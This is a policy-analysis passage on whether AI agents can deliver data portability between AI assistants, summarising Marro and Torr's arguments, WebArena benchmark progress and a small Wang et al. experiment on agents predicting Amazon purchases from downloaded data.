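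Marro and Torr write that services do not connect today because engineers have to write and maintain a connection for each pair of services, large platforms profit from keeping users in, and terms of service often forbid automated access. They think agents greatly weaken the first two barriers. An agent can read descriptions of two data formats, work out which fields match and write a program to convert one into the other. If a service offers no interface for programs, the agent can use its website as a person would, by clicking buttons and copying text. A company therefore can't keep software out of a website it still wants people to use.

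Agents' success rates on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on realistic websites, rose from about 9% in March 2023 to 72% in January 2026, close to the human score of 78%. The teacher could soon have an agent log in to her old assistant and copy every conversation into the new one.

This would make leaving easier, but it would not replace a legal right to the data, because the agent can copy only what the service displays. The teacher's agent could not copy any notes about her that the service keeps hidden, and the retailer's agent could not copy a fine-tuned model from a website.

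Providers can also resist. Marro and Torr mention that Cloudflare, which protects many websites, leads suspected AI crawlers through pages of meaningless text to waste their resources. They also acknowledge that agents may leave out fields or match them wrongly without anyone noticing. If an agent copied each conversation correctly 99% of the time, about three of a user's 300 conversations would be copied incorrectly, and the user would not know which. If the law required the old provider to list everything it holds, the user could check the copy against that list.

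The strongest agents also come from companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, whose assistants people may want to leave. Google has more reason to let its agent help the teacher leave ChatGPT than to let it help her leave Gemini. Marro and Torr accept that lock-in could move from the services to the agents that connect them, and they recommend open-source agents and shared protocols as protection.

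Marro and Torr argue that rules arrive slowly and cover narrow areas, so agents can provide portability while legislators catch up. They don't claim that agents make regulation unnecessary, and they think agents still need a legal framework. Anyone arguing against mandates therefore has to go further than they do.

Wang and colleagues' small experiment suggests which rules agents might replace. Fifteen people downloaded their data from Amazon and Google and had Claude-based agents predict what they would buy on Amazon over the next three months. The agents ranked lists that mixed the real purchases with 40 products the person had not bought. They put at least one real purchase in their top five in 86.6% of 351 tests with only Amazon's data, and in 90.0% with Google's data as well.

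The gain was modest, the group was small, and none of the participants was moving to a new assistant. But the agents used files from two companies that had never agreed on a common format. If agents can do this reliably, governments have less need to standardise how AI services store memory. They would still need to make providers release that memory, because the agents in this experiment could work only with data that Amazon and Google had let people download.
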